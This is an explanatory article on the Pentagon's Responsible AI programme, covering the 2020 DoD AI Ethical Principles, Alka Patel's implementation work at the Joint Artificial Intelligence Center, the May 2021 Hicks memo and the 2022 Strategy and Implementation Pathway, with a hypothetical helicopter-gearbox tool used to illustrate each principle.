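# Responsible AI at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center: Alka Patel's programme and the 2022 implementation plan

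## The ethical principles of 2020 and the hiring of Alka Patel

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted the five DoD AI Ethical Principles, which require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department gave the job of putting them into practice to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), its first central AI office, where Alka Patel, a lawyer from outside the military, led the work from January 2020 to October 2021. The department calls the whole approach, from design to use in the field, Responsible AI (RAI). According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the department closed the JAIC in 2022 and replaced it with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In the same year the department published a plan of 64 tasks for carrying out the principles.

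### The JAIC and its brief

Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, created the JAIC with a memo of 27 June 2018 and placed it under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. Its main purpose was to speed up the use of AI, and it was to supply common standards, tools, shared data and expertise to the department's components (its military services, combatant commands and defence agencies). According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), components had to coordinate with Deasy on any AI initiative that cost more than $15 million a year, while smaller projects stayed with whoever ran them.

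The JAIC had a coordinating role with limited authority. Its director, the Air Force general Jack Shanahan (no relation to the deputy secretary), explained in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, that the centre would not control the execution of the larger projects or the components' AI funding. The centre was also new. In August 2019, by his account in MilitarySpot's *DoD Seeks Ethicist to Guide Deployment of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it had about 60 employees and a budget request of $268 million. A year earlier it had a skeleton crew and no funds.

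Ethics was part of the JAIC's brief from the start. Patrick Shanahan's memo called for a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety" in its first paragraph. In the public summary of its 2018 AI strategy, the Department of Defense tasked the JAIC with facilitating work on governance, ethics and safety, along with planning, policy and cybersecurity.

### Drafting and adoption

The principles grew out of a protest at Google. Some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to pick out objects and people in surveillance video with AI, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis then asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee of outside advisers chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*,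 saw the request as an attempt to head off more resistance in Silicon Valley, whose engineers the military would need. The principles were also meant to fill a gap, since a 2012 directive covered autonomy in weapons but not the wider uses of AI, as PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* noted.

The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months developing the principles. It held two public listening sessions and three expert roundtables, collected almost 200 pages of public comments and heard from more than 100 people, including AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It also tested its draft in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise, according to its published proposal, *AI Principles*. The members approved the text unanimously on 31 October 2019. They meant it to address only new questions that the law of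 war and the department's other rules might not cover, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019).

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles on 21 February 2020, and Deasy and Jack Shanahan announced them three days later. They apply to combat and non-combat uses alike. The wording had changed in all five since the board's vote, as a comparison with the adopted text in the JAIC's *A Closer Look* shows:

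| Principle | Adopted wording | The board's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for AI's development, deployment and use | "Human beings" remain responsible for all of that and for "outcomes" too |
| Equitable | The department "will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | Steps to "avoid" bias that "would inadvertently cause harm to persons" |
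| Traceable | "Relevant personnel" have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, with "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation | The same, but for "technical experts" |
| Reliable | Capabilities have "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing of their "safety, security, and effectiveness" in those uses throughout their lives | A "well-defined domain of use", with testing of "robustness" in place of effectiveness |
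| Governable | Systems can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and the department can "disengage or deactivate" any that show "unintended behavior" | "Human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |

Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reported that Shanahan attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said the "spirit and intent" of the board's text had survived. He pointed out that "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts". That is true, but the text on shutting systems down became weaker. Klare reported that an early draft called only for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system. Some board members thought this left too much to chance and got "human or automated" added. The adopted text returned to nearly the wording they had objected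 to. Other edits had mixed effects. The principles no longer explicitly make people responsible for outcomes, but they now cover bias that does not harm a person.

When the Pentagon adopted the principles, the JAIC became the focal point for implementing them across the department. The Defense Innovation Board had already proposed it for four of twelve follow-up tasks: advising the secretary on making the principles last as official policy, sorting the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, assessing how well components were applying the principles, and holding an annual conference. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the board also noted that the defence authorization act for 2019 obliged the JAIC's director to work with other officials on ethical and legal policies for AI in operations.

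### The principles applied to an invented system

A hypothetical example shows how much the five principles settle. Suppose a contractor builds a tool that uses vibration and temperature readings from transport helicopters to estimate each gearbox's chance of failing within the next 50 flight hours. Mechanics inspect any gearbox with an estimate above 20 per cent.

Under the responsible principle, identifiable people would have to answer for the tool: the programme manager who accepts it, the officer who sets the 20 per cent line, and the crew chief who clears an aircraft to fly. The crew chief would also have to exercise judgment and not just follow the score. The principle does not define how much judgment is "appropriate". The board defended the word by quoting US diplomats, who had argued in 2016 that no single level of human judgment could suit every autonomous weapon. But if a gearbox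 scored 12 per cent and then failed in flight, the adopted text would offer no guidance on dividing the blame between the crew chief, the officer and the contractor.

Bias can matter in a machine shop too. If most of the training data came from desert bases, the scores may be less accurate for helicopters that fly over salt water, which would put their crews at greater risk. The developers would have to look for such gaps and reduce them, without knowing how small a gap is acceptable. They might also introduce some bias deliberately, by making the tool flag too many gearboxes, because an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a crash. The board accepted that "not all bias is bad", and it avoided the word "fairness" because the department wants an unfair advantage in combat.

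Traceability would require a good deal of paperwork. The board suggested datasheets, which are standard records of where a dataset came from, how its creators collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. It also suggested logs of who used a system and for what purpose. The contractor for the gearbox tool would supply such records, and the mechanics would learn how to interpret a score of 20 per cent. But a mechanic, a test engineer and a squadron commander need different depths of understanding, and somebody has to decide how much each needs to know. Somebody also has to get the contractor to agree to supply the records, since a company may regard its training data as a trade secret.

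To meet the reliable principle, the makers would define the use narrowly (this gearbox, these sensors, these aircraft), test the tool within it, and test again whenever new data changed the model. The principle sets no pass mark. A harder problem is that there may be no ground truth to check an output against, a point the board raised about predictive systems in general. When mechanics remove a gearbox that scored 35 per cent, taking it apart may reveal wear, but nobody learns whether it would have lasted another 50 hours. False alarms therefore often go undetected, while missed failures come to light.

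The governable principle would require a way to detect that the scores had gone wrong and to switch the tool off. The mechanics could then go back to inspecting at fixed intervals. The principle does not specify who may switch the tool off, on what evidence, or whether a person has to do it. An automatic cut-off would satisfy the adopted wording as well as a commander's order would. The board also thought it less important for a system to detect that it had left its intended domain in mature and low-risk applications, so someone would first have to decide whether a gearbox tool is low-risk.

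The Defense Innovation Board knew that it was leaving others to put the principles into practice. It wrote in its supporting document that they would apply differently in different cases and that some might override others. Shanahan called implementation the "really challenging part". A programme office would need thresholds, templates, contract clauses and lines of authority before it could act on the principles.

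### The promised ethicist

At a press briefing on 30 August 2019, Shanahan had already said that the JAIC would hire "someone who has a deep background in ethics" to work with the department's lawyers. He called the post a top priority and said that two years earlier he could not have conceived of such a hire. Nextgov's *The Pentagon is looking for an AI ethicist* (2019) linked the plan to the protests by technology workers, but Shanahan denied that Google's departure from Maven had anything to do with it. In a later story that SDQuebec reposted, he still spoke of hiring one person, but now described the post as "technical standards [expert] / ethicist".

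By the time he announced the principles in February 2020, the description had changed again. MeriTalk quoted him as saying he had kept his commitment "to hire someone to lead our work on implementation of AI ethics principles", but he did not name her. Later that week a JAIC spokesman, Lieutenant Commander Arlo Abrahamson, confirmed that it was Patel, who had been at the centre since January, according to her LinkedIn profile.

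Patel had degrees in materials engineering, business and law, according to her biography on the Thrival Festival website. She spent nine years in private practice as a patent attorney, then worked at the bank BNY Mellon as managing director and senior counsel, negotiating commercial contracts and dealing with privacy and risk. She then helped start a centre on risk and regulation at Carnegie Mellon University and became its executive director. The centre worked on AI, data analytics and cybersecurity. She also chaired the Partnership for Advancing Responsible Technology and, from July 2019, was a research intern at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Her experience was some way from a philosopher's idea of the "deep background in ethics" that Shanahan had advertised, but it was arguably a better fit for the work. Most of the gaps in the gearbox example concern contract terms, record-keeping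 and the allocation of risk, which bank lawyers handle routinely.

Abrahamson did not say whether Patel was the promised ethicist. In Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics*, he said that when Shanahan spoke of hiring an ethicist, "his intent was to hire a team", and this "was always the intent". This is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's 2019 statements, each of which described one person. FedScoop's *DOD hires policy team to implement AI principles* described a "two-member team" under Patel, who also had to advise on technical and policy aspects of AI adoption more broadly. The JAIC's policy staff were to produce procurement guidance, technological safeguards, organisational controls, risk mitigation strategies and training measures. Patel was also to lead a department-wide subcommittee.

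Lindsey Sheppard, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was pleased with the hiring but called it only "step one". Step two was to make sure that the team could influence how the department developed and deployed AI. She told Nextgov that she was waiting to see whether the new hires would be "effectively sidelined within the bureaucracy". She did not object to the change from one ethicist to a team, because she thought anyone with both the necessary expertise and the ability to succeed in the Pentagon's bureaucracy would be a "unicorn" and the department would never fill the post. She also hoped the staff had "a good travel budget" so that they could get away from their desks and learn what people in the field needed.

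The JAIC's terms of reference supported her worry about the bureaucracy. Patel's office could coordinate the large AI projects but could not direct them or withhold their money, and it had no authority over the small ones. Abrahamson said that the JAIC would "make these implementation measures available to the department", but this did not oblige programme offices to use them.

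## The subcommittee, the Champions pilot and the first tools, 2020 to early 2021

Patel's team could not order anyone to apply the principles, so in 2020 it worked through meetings, training and sample documents. *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*, a JAIC progress report from January 2021, sorted this work into four "pillars": people (a training pilot for 15 staff), processes (a documentation template the centre had tried on one project), partnerships (dealings with contractors and allied militaries) and policy (a department-wide committee).

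### The RAI Subcommittee

In March 2020, Patel's team launched the RAI Subcommittee under the department's existing AI Working Group. Its roughly 50 members represented all the major components and met monthly for the rest of the year. They came from the Joint Staff, the military services and the Office of the General Counsel, according to MeriTalk's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to Train AI Champions*. Rivers (2020), in *JAIC Creates Subcommittee for DoD AI Ethics Oversight*, also lists the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds the department's more speculative research.

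The subcommittee's main task was to write a policy document that went into more ethical and legal detail than the principles did. It was also meant to develop frameworks for buying and using AI, and to analyse risks so that programmes could take them into account. The JAIC did not describe the subcommittee as having the power to approve or stop projects.

The document took longer than the JAIC expected. FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance* reported, six months after the department adopted the principles, that the centre hoped to get a detailed guide to employees across the department within another six months. The guide would explain how each principle applied to anything from back-office software to lethal weapons, and would give contracting officers and software developers a "shared vocabulary". But the discussions were still mainly inside the JAIC. In January 2021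 the centre was still promising the guide, by then called a strategy and implementation guide. Potomac Officers Club, a site for defence contractors, noted that the guidance was still not final when Patel left in October.

### The Responsible AI Champions

The training pilot was meant to teach the principles to people in ordinary jobs, then send them back to those jobs as advocates. Microsoft had tried something similar for its own AI governance, according to FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* (2020). FedScoop's report in early April described participants from across the department, but in the end all 15 came from the JAIC. Patel told MeriTalk that they worked in areas such as human resources, acquisition, budgeting and the centre's mission teams. One participant was Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing and evaluation.

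The course began in late April 2020, while the JAIC was teleworking because of the pandemic, and lasted nine weeks. Experts from several disciplines taught an initial training and then weekly sessions, using a mix of taught content, breakout discussions and case studies. Patel said she wanted "an experiential learning process" rather than a lecture series. Some of the goals the JAIC (2020) set out in May were basic: participants should understand why AI differs from other technologies, why ethics matters, and what the five principles mean. They also discussed how the principles and their own jobs could shape each other.

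The job-by-job approach makes sense for principles this general. In the invented gearbox case, an engineer could easily miss questions that other staff might ask. A budget officer might ask whether the programme had money to retest the model after each update, and a contracting officer might ask whether the government would receive the training-data records.

Graduates were to teach colleagues in their own areas, help define the principles through engineering practice, and inform policy. They were also to be the organisation's "eyes and ears on the ground", looking for new chances to apply the principles and escalating any concerns. Escalation looks like the weakest part of the design. Nine weeks of training gave a Champion no authority to delay a project, so a warning would have an effect only if whoever received it acted on it. In January 2021 Patel still listed "governance structures for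 escalation and decisioning" among the things the department had to look at.

The JAIC (2020) announced the end of the pilot on 8 July and said it wanted to expand the programme because of its "proven initial success" and "very positive feedback" from the participants. The only evidence it offered of success was this feedback from 15 of its own employees. It gave no test scores, no comparison of what they knew before and after, and no example of a project that had changed. It could hardly have shown more, because the course had ended only the week before and the graduates had had almost no time to teach anyone or raise a concern.

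Two months later, the Department of Defense's *DoD AI Education Strategy* (2020) set a higher standard, calling for standard pre-assessments and further assessment throughout a course to measure whether training worked. The nearest thing to evidence that the course affected anyone's work is Pinelis's remark in August 2020 that her staff had "tried to build ethics into every piece" of testing. The course may have contributed to that, but she did not say so, and ethics was already part of the JAIC's brief.

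Patel was then talking to the services and other components about a larger programme. In January 2021 she announced a second pilot for that spring, in the wider department. She told Nextgov that it would have similar goals but a different format (*How the Pentagon's AI Center Aims to Advance 'Responsible AI Literacy' in 2021*, 2021). She also wanted a network of Champions across the components who could help one another and report back on what future policy should cover.

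It is unclear whether the second pilot ever ran. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), a two-page Department of Defense fact sheet, does not include the Champions among its examples of progress in training, though so short a list could easily omit a real programme. Later documents kept the idea. The May 2021 memo reused the training, and the 2022 Pathway included plans for yearly courses.

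In October 2020 the JAIC started a pilot AI course for a larger group, 84 acquisition and requirements staff from across the department, and included AI ethics in it. These staff decided what the department would ask for and buy, so even a short session with them may have mattered more than nine weeks with the JAIC's own staff.

### The principles in contracts

When the department announced the principles in February 2020, Jack Shanahan spoke of putting "non-obligatory language in contracts" to ask companies how they planned to follow them. He was "not suggesting enforcement at the beginning", according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). In March the JAIC included the principles in its request for proposals for the Joint Warfighting National Mission Initiative, a programme to develop AI for military operations. It put them in the statement of work, which sets out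 what a contractor has to do.

This sounds firmer than what Shanahan had described. The JAIC's spokesman, Abrahamson, spoke of areas where "we expect vendors to comply", with Patel's team giving guidance throughout acquisition and development. But the JAIC did not publish the request, and it declined to tell FedScoop what guidance it was giving contractors. Outsiders therefore could not tell what, if anything, bidders had to document.

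On 18 May the JAIC and the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, awarded the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year, $800 million order. Booz Allen Hamilton (2020) described its role as "prime systems integrator", which meant working with other companies to develop the technology, so the principles would have to reach those companies too. Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's chief technology officer, said this would be one of the first times the department had tried to embed such policies in practice. He also mentioned a "huge internal debate" about how to express the principles in code, according to MeriTalk.

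In April 2021 the JAIC made a more open request, publicly seeking companies to prepare data for AI systems across the department. The JAIC's *Enabling AI Data Readiness in the Department of Defense* explained the terms. Every order under the contract would include a task requiring the contractor to demonstrate how its products addressed the principles or helped to reduce ethical risks. The contract also covered related services, such as technology for finding bias in data. The required demonstration was an improvement on a general reference to ethics because a contracting officer can check whether a company has delivered it, but the JAIC did not explain what would make a demonstration good enough.

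### Project Salus and the model card

The JAIC tried its first documentation tool on Project Salus, a system it built in the early weeks of the pandemic for the National Guard and Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for North America. Salus combined public information, such as census data, with retailers' records of what was leaving their shelves. It used this data to predict COVID-19 hotspots, panic buying and shortages, down to the zip code and sometimes the individual store, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon Will Use AI to Predict Panic Buying, COVID-19 Hotspots* (2020). In earlier disasters, National Guard units had counted bottles of water in shops. Salus sent its predictions to the displays that commanders already used.

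A model card is a short, standard record that accompanies a trained model, so that people who did not build it can judge whether it suits their purpose. It normally states what the model is for, what data its developers used, how well it performs and where it is likely to fail. The JAIC later adopted related records called data cards. Its *Enabling AI with Data Cards* (2021) said these would cover intended uses, labelling and validation methods, a model's performance and limitations, and any biases or ethical issues.

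The JAIC reported using a model card for Salus but did not describe its contents. The card probably should have noted that sales figures from the JAIC's retail partners contained little information about neighbourhoods where people shopped elsewhere. If the predictions were worse there, a shortage could go unnoticed. The card probably also should have noted that shopping habits from the first weeks of the pandemic might not predict those of the following winter.

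Such warnings matter most when a system is put to a new use, and the JAIC had wider uses in mind for Salus. Mulchandani hoped it would become "the supply and logistics platform for all the services", with users plugging in different datasets. Abrahamson called it a prototype for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a large effort to link weapons, vehicles and personnel. An officer who received a panic-buying model through that programme would need to know what its makers had tested it for.

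A model card records problems, but someone has to read it and act on them. The JAIC aimed to make model cards part of the normal workflow on all its projects. It started with one test case, and in September 2021 it was still working out its process for data cards.

### Harms analysis and the problem of measurement

In January 2021 the JAIC was also still developing a harms analysis and a risk assessment for use throughout a product's life. It wanted to build both, along with checkpoints, into the Joint Common Foundation, its shared platform for developing AI, so that developers would come across them in their normal work.

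Patel described what such an analysis would involve at a university event reported in Brown's *How Responsible Artificial Intelligence Is Shaping the Future* (2021). She said her team was present "at the very beginning when the problem is being framed" and considered who had a stake in the system, what harm it might do and which tests and metrics the developers would need. Salus, the panic-buying tool, came up in the same discussion, but it is an awkward example. The JAIC took two weeks to get from concept to a fielded prototype, and a legal review was still under way in April 2020, according to FedScoop's *JAIC’s new Project Salus links up supply-chain data in fight against coronavirus* (2020). Mulchandani said that the project complied with privacy law and looked for trends in buying, not at any individual's purchases. It is unclear how much thought the team gave to other harms in those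 two weeks.

Pinelis described a more basic difficulty in Nextgov's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020). Ethical requirements are "very qualitative", she said, and her testers had to turn them into something objective and quantifiable for each product. The JAIC had bought test harnesses, software that let a company submit its model, get results and try again. A harness can measure error rates, including how they differ between groups or places, but not whether an officer exercised "appropriate" judgment. Pinelis expected the department to hold off on more ambitious uses of AI until it knew how to test whether they followed the principles. Few JAIC programmes were then mature enough for every kind of testing the centre planned.

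### Patel's approach

Patel thought that many of the principles were rooted in good engineering, but that the department also had to change its culture and operating structures so that staff knew what to look for and had somewhere to take a problem. She said ethics was "everybody's job" and did not want people to leave it to the technologists or see it as an obstacle. She conceded to FedScoop, however, that it might look like one if rival countries put fewer limits on their own military AI.

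Patel wanted the JAIC to write the guidance and the components to decide how to carry it out, since their resources, workflows and structures differed. This makes sense, because a maintenance depot and an intelligence agency do not need the same checklist, but it also meant that a component could interpret a vague term however it liked.

Paul Lewis, an ethics director at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and a former Pentagon lawyer, wanted the department to clarify terms such as "appropriate" and "unintended bias" (Federal News Network, *Challenges of DoD's Ethical Principles for AI*, 2020). Patel argued instead that people across the department had to understand the principles before it could issue meaningful policy. She had a point, since any detailed rules written in 2020 would have rested on very little experience. But a course could not teach staff what level of judgment was appropriate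 unless someone had already decided that.

Patel told an industry event in early 2021 that companies selling AI to the Pentagon might have their own principles and processes. She said the two sides therefore needed "interoperability" in culture and process as well as in technology, Smith reported for MeriTalk. The same applied to allies who shared systems with the United States. In September 2020 the JAIC hosted the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum of 13 nations that initially discussed only responsible AI. By September 2022 the United States had 16 partners in the forum.

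In *AI Ethical Principles* (2020), a commentary for the Singaporean institute RSIS, Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security in Washington credited the JAIC with "important strides". But she argued that its mandate far exceeded its authority and resources, and cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that it lacked "directive or budget authorities".

On 1 January 2021, Congress passed the annual defence authorization act over President Trump's veto. The act let the JAIC buy technology under its own authority and made it report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. It also ordered the department to assess how well it could acquire ethically developed AI and to set up a board to advise on AI, including its ethics. Lamberth welcomed the changes, but she told Nextgov that bureaucratic resistance would "almost certainly" slow adoption, partly because of the department's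 size and partly because many people in it knew little about AI.

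## The May 2021 memo, the Working Council and Patel's departure

On 26 May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, signed a three-page memo on implementing Responsible AI. Patel's team had relied on persuasion for more than a year, and the offices it had been trying to persuade now had orders from above. The Department of Defense (2021) addressed the memo to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands and the directors of the defence agencies. It announced the memo on 1 June, according to Defense One's *DoD Outlines Tenets of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

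Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and applied them to all of the department's AI "of any scale", in business as well as in warfighting. The JAIC's earlier coordination rule had applied only to larger projects.

The department could not have listed everything the memo covered. GAO reported in March 2022 that the inventory the JAIC gave Congress in April 2021 listed 685 AI projects but left out classified work, and that the JAIC could not estimate how many projects it had missed. Components also disagreed on what counted as AI. Half of the officials GAO surveyed used the definition in a recent law, and 24 per cent used the department's own. An office could have followed the memo in good faith and still overlooked software that another office would have called AI.

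### The six foundational tenets

Hicks divided the work into six areas called "foundational tenets", which are not additional ethical rules. The invented tool for predicting helicopter gearbox failures helps show what each area would involve.

Governance meant setting up oversight in each component and across the department, with written guidelines and incentives to follow them. The Army, for example, might name an official responsible for its AI projects. A mechanic could then tell that official if the gearbox scores looked wrong.

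Much of the work on warfighter trust was technical. Besides education and training, Hicks wanted a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. For example, the gearbox tool might warn a mechanic that a score was a rough guess because the training data included few helicopters of that age. The mechanic could then record what the gearbox looked like inside. Hicks wanted AI to be "trusted and trustworthy". Trustworthiness matters because a crew that trusts a bad tool may be worse off than one that ignores it.

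The tenet on the product and acquisition lifecycle covered tools, policies and guidance for managing a system's risks from the design stage onwards. For the gearbox tool, this could mean a risk review before each stage of development and a standard contract clause requiring the company to hand over its records of the training data.

Requirements validation comes earlier, when the military formally describes a capability it needs. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, approves requirements that matter to several services, and Hicks wanted RAI included in them. If the gearbox tool were required to be as accurate for helicopters flying over salt water as for those in the desert, the department could reject a contractor's tool that failed at sea. Of the six tenets, this one probably offered the most direct way to give a principle practical force.

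The ecosystem tenet concerned cooperation with other agencies, universities, companies and allies. For example, the department and an ally that flew the same helicopter might agree on which test records to exchange. The workforce tenet covered recruiting, training and keeping people with the right skills, such as testers who could check the tool for bias. It overlapped with the warfighter trust tenet, since both included training.

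### The RAI Working Council

Hicks gave the job of turning the tenets into a plan to a new RAI Working Council under the JAIC's director. The three military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force) had to send representatives, and so did 15 other bodies:

- the Joint Staff and Special Operations Command
- the six under secretaries' offices, which handle acquisition, finance, intelligence, policy, personnel and research
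- the general counsel, the inspector general and the privacy office
- the directors of operational testing and of cost assessment
- the chief data officer and the chief information officer

Each body had to name its representative in writing, and that person had to be a colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of equivalent rank. Special Operations Command was the only combatant command on the list. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had taken part in the earlier subcommittee, was not listed, although the research under secretary's office oversees it. The JAIC could admit other components.

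The subcommittee had about 50 members from all the major components, so the council may well have been smaller. But the council's members had a firmer mandate, because the deputy secretary had ordered their offices to take part. The order addressed an existing problem. An official in the intelligence under secretary's office told GAO that the JAIC's subcommittees in general tended to discuss basic issues and that the services and defence agencies attended poorly. The required rank may also have helped, since a colonel can often negotiate for an office, though committing a service to new spending usually takes someone more senior.

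The council also had a more definite task than the subcommittee, which had been working on a policy document whose timing was up to the JAIC. Hicks wanted three products from the council by fixed dates: a Strategy and Implementation Pathway, recommendations on acquisition, and a framework for finding and developing staff. The Pathway had to contain practical actions with timelines and, where applicable, metrics. This was a sensible demand, since GAO found that only one of nine earlier AI strategies and plans in the department fully set out its activities, milestones and performance measures.

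The subcommittee seems to have continued for a while alongside the council. In a survey from June to October 2021, GAO found that defence intelligence organisations' unclassified dealings with the JAIC generally concerned the subcommittee and the sharing of lessons learned.

Council members were to take training based on the Champions pilot within 30 days of their appointment. The pilot had lasted more than two months, so the JAIC would have had to shorten the course or count the first session as meeting the deadline.

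### The JAIC's power over other components' projects

Hicks made the JAIC the department's "coordinator" for RAI strategy, guidance and policy, and told its director to "develop, assess, and report on" implementation. She did not give the JAIC authority to approve, suspend or change another component's projects, or to withhold their funding. She also set no penalty for ignoring the principles and no budget for the work.

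If JAIC staff learned that the Army was about to field the gearbox tool without testing it on helicopters that flew over salt water, they could offer to help with the tests or raise the matter in the council. If the Army went ahead anyway, the JAIC's director, who now reported directly to Hicks, could appeal to her, and she could tell the Army to wait. The JAIC's influence therefore depended on how often it was willing to ask her to overrule a service, and a gearbox tool would probably have been too minor to take to her.

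The JAIC would also have to find out about the problem. In September 2021 Hicks gave its director the authority to access, share and reuse other components' data and models, according to GAO. Staff who examined a model under that authority might notice its flaws, but they still could not stop its use.

The JAIC had some reason to avoid such disputes, and was not well placed to police the components, because its main job depended on their goodwill. In November 2020 it had announced a shift from building AI demonstrations to helping components adopt AI, according to a separate GAO report. In June 2021, less than four weeks after the RAI memo, Hicks launched an initiative under which the JAIC would send teams of experts to help combatant commands put AI to use faster.

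GAO found in March 2022 that the department still had not fully defined the JAIC's responsibilities or identified which organisations had to collaborate with it. Respondents from 20 of the 39 organisations surveyed thought unclear roles were hindering collaboration.

Several of the council's members represented offices with more leverage than the JAIC. The comptroller and the cost assessment office help shape budgets, the acquisition under secretary oversees major purchases, and the director of operational testing reports on whether major systems work. If these offices wrote the principles into their own procedures, a careless project could face obstacles even without a JAIC veto. Hicks asked the council to recommend changes to acquisition, but the memo itself did not change any procurement rules.

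In *DoD Policy Calls for "Responsible AI" in Defense Procurements of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the law firm Perkins Coie told contractors to expect the principles in contract requirements and in the criteria for choosing between bids. It noted that some of the JAIC's own contracts already included them.

### The 2021 deadlines

Hicks set most of the deadlines as a number of days from her signature. In calendar dates, the timetable looked like this:

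| Deadline in 2021 | What was due | Public evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Written names of the council's representatives | No published list, but the finished Pathway credits the council |
| 9 July at the latest | Training for the representatives | None |
| 24 August | Initial Pathway | None |
| 23 September | Report on acquisition | None |
| 1 October | Presentation on the workforce to a council under the deputy secretary | None |
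| 23 October | Final Pathway | Published on 22 June 2022 |

The missing items were internal, so the council may have delivered some or all of them without announcing them publicly. Later audits suggest that, if it did, the work on acquisition and the workforce had limited effect. In June 2023 GAO found that the department still had no department-wide guidance for components on acquiring AI. In a later audit, MeriTalk reported, GAO found that the department had not assigned responsibility for the remaining steps to define and identify its AI workforce. Without those steps, the department could not identify which positions required AI skills. Hicks had asked only for recommendations, so a good report on acquisition could have existed in September 2021 without leading to any change.

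In *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), the new CDAO claimed that personnel "at every level" had received RAI education since September 2020, but it gave no numbers and did not mention the council's course.

### Patel's departure

Patel left the JAIC on 1 October 2021, the day the workforce presentation was due and three weeks before the deadline for the final Pathway. She announced her departure on LinkedIn, writing that there was "still much more to do", as Johnson reported for MeriTalk. She described her work as covering the workplace, acquisition, policy and international dialogues. FedScoop's *DOD's AI ethics lead Alka Patel departs* gave no reason for her leaving but noted that she had mentioned moving back to Pittsburgh.

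FedScoop also reported that the guidance she had been drafting was still unfinished. This was probably the "strategy and implementation guide" that the JAIC had promised in January. The council seems to have taken over the job, since the Pathway has a very similar title, but it is unclear how much of her draft survived.

An organisation chart dated 13 October (JAIC, 2021) shows that the JAIC kept a Responsible AI unit after Patel left. In January 2022 the centre created the post of chief of AI assurance, which combined ethics policy with testing, and gave it to Jane Pinelis, its former head of testing and a graduate of the Champions pilot. Combining the two made sense because Pinelis had already described how hard it was for testers to turn ethical requirements into measurements. But she held the post part-time while also working as chief AI engineer at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory,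 according to DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for 'AI assurance'*. The department did not appoint a new full-time lead until nearly nine months after Patel's departure, when FedScoop confirmed that Diane Staheli, an AI ethics and research specialist, would run the Responsible AI division of the successor office.

### The delay to June 2022

The council had 150 days to produce the final Pathway, but the department published it after 392 days. Neither the department nor the press coverage gave a reason for the eight-month delay. On 17 May 2022 Pinelis said at an Atlantic Council event that the plan was awaiting Hicks's signature (Defense One, *The Pentagon Is Closing in on 'Ethical' AI Implementation*, 2022). The CDAO traced the Pathway to the May 2021 memo without mentioning the missed deadline.

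File labels in the published version of the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) suggest that staff revised the document on 3 June and that Hicks signed it on 15 June. If so, the wait for her signature lasted at least four weeks. The plan was already almost seven months late when Pinelis spoke.

The department's reorganisation is the most obvious possible cause of the delay, because it replaced the JAIC, which was supposed to coordinate the plan. Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO on 8 December 2021, and the new office started work in February 2022. FedScoop reported that it aimed to finish moving staff and resources by 1 October. But the Pathway was already more than six weeks overdue when Hicks gave the order, so the merger can explain the missed deadline only if preparations for it had interfered earlier. No official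 publicly blamed the merger or Patel's departure for the delay.

The original deadline may have been unrealistic. The Defense Innovation Board had taken 15 months to draft five principles, while the council had five months to propose practical actions for much of the department. Its members also had to negotiate over work that their own offices might end up doing.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the department that helps the military buy commercial technology, published its own responsible AI guidelines for companies before the Pathway came out, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). When the department released the Pathway on 22 June 2022, it put Staheli in charge of carrying it out, and Pinelis was to provide executive-level guidance.

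## The 2022 Pathway and how much of it was carried out by 2026

The Pathway turned the six tenets of the May 2021 memo into 64 numbered tasks, called lines of effort, and made an office responsible for each. Its overall goal was trust, on the reasoning that troops and commanders hesitate to use AI they are unsure about and would adopt it sooner if it were carefully developed and tested.

### How the Pathway works

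The first digit of a task's number gives its tenet, so line 1.1.2 belongs to governance and line 6.3.1 to the workforce. Diane Staheli, the CDAO's Responsible AI chief, said in the office's December 2022 interview *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* that it had been important to be "extremely specific in defining the actions".

According to GAO, the CDAO provides central guidance and policy, while the components carry out the tasks in their own organisations. Patel had favoured the same division of work. The Pathway also made the RAI Working Council permanent and had it report to the CDAO.

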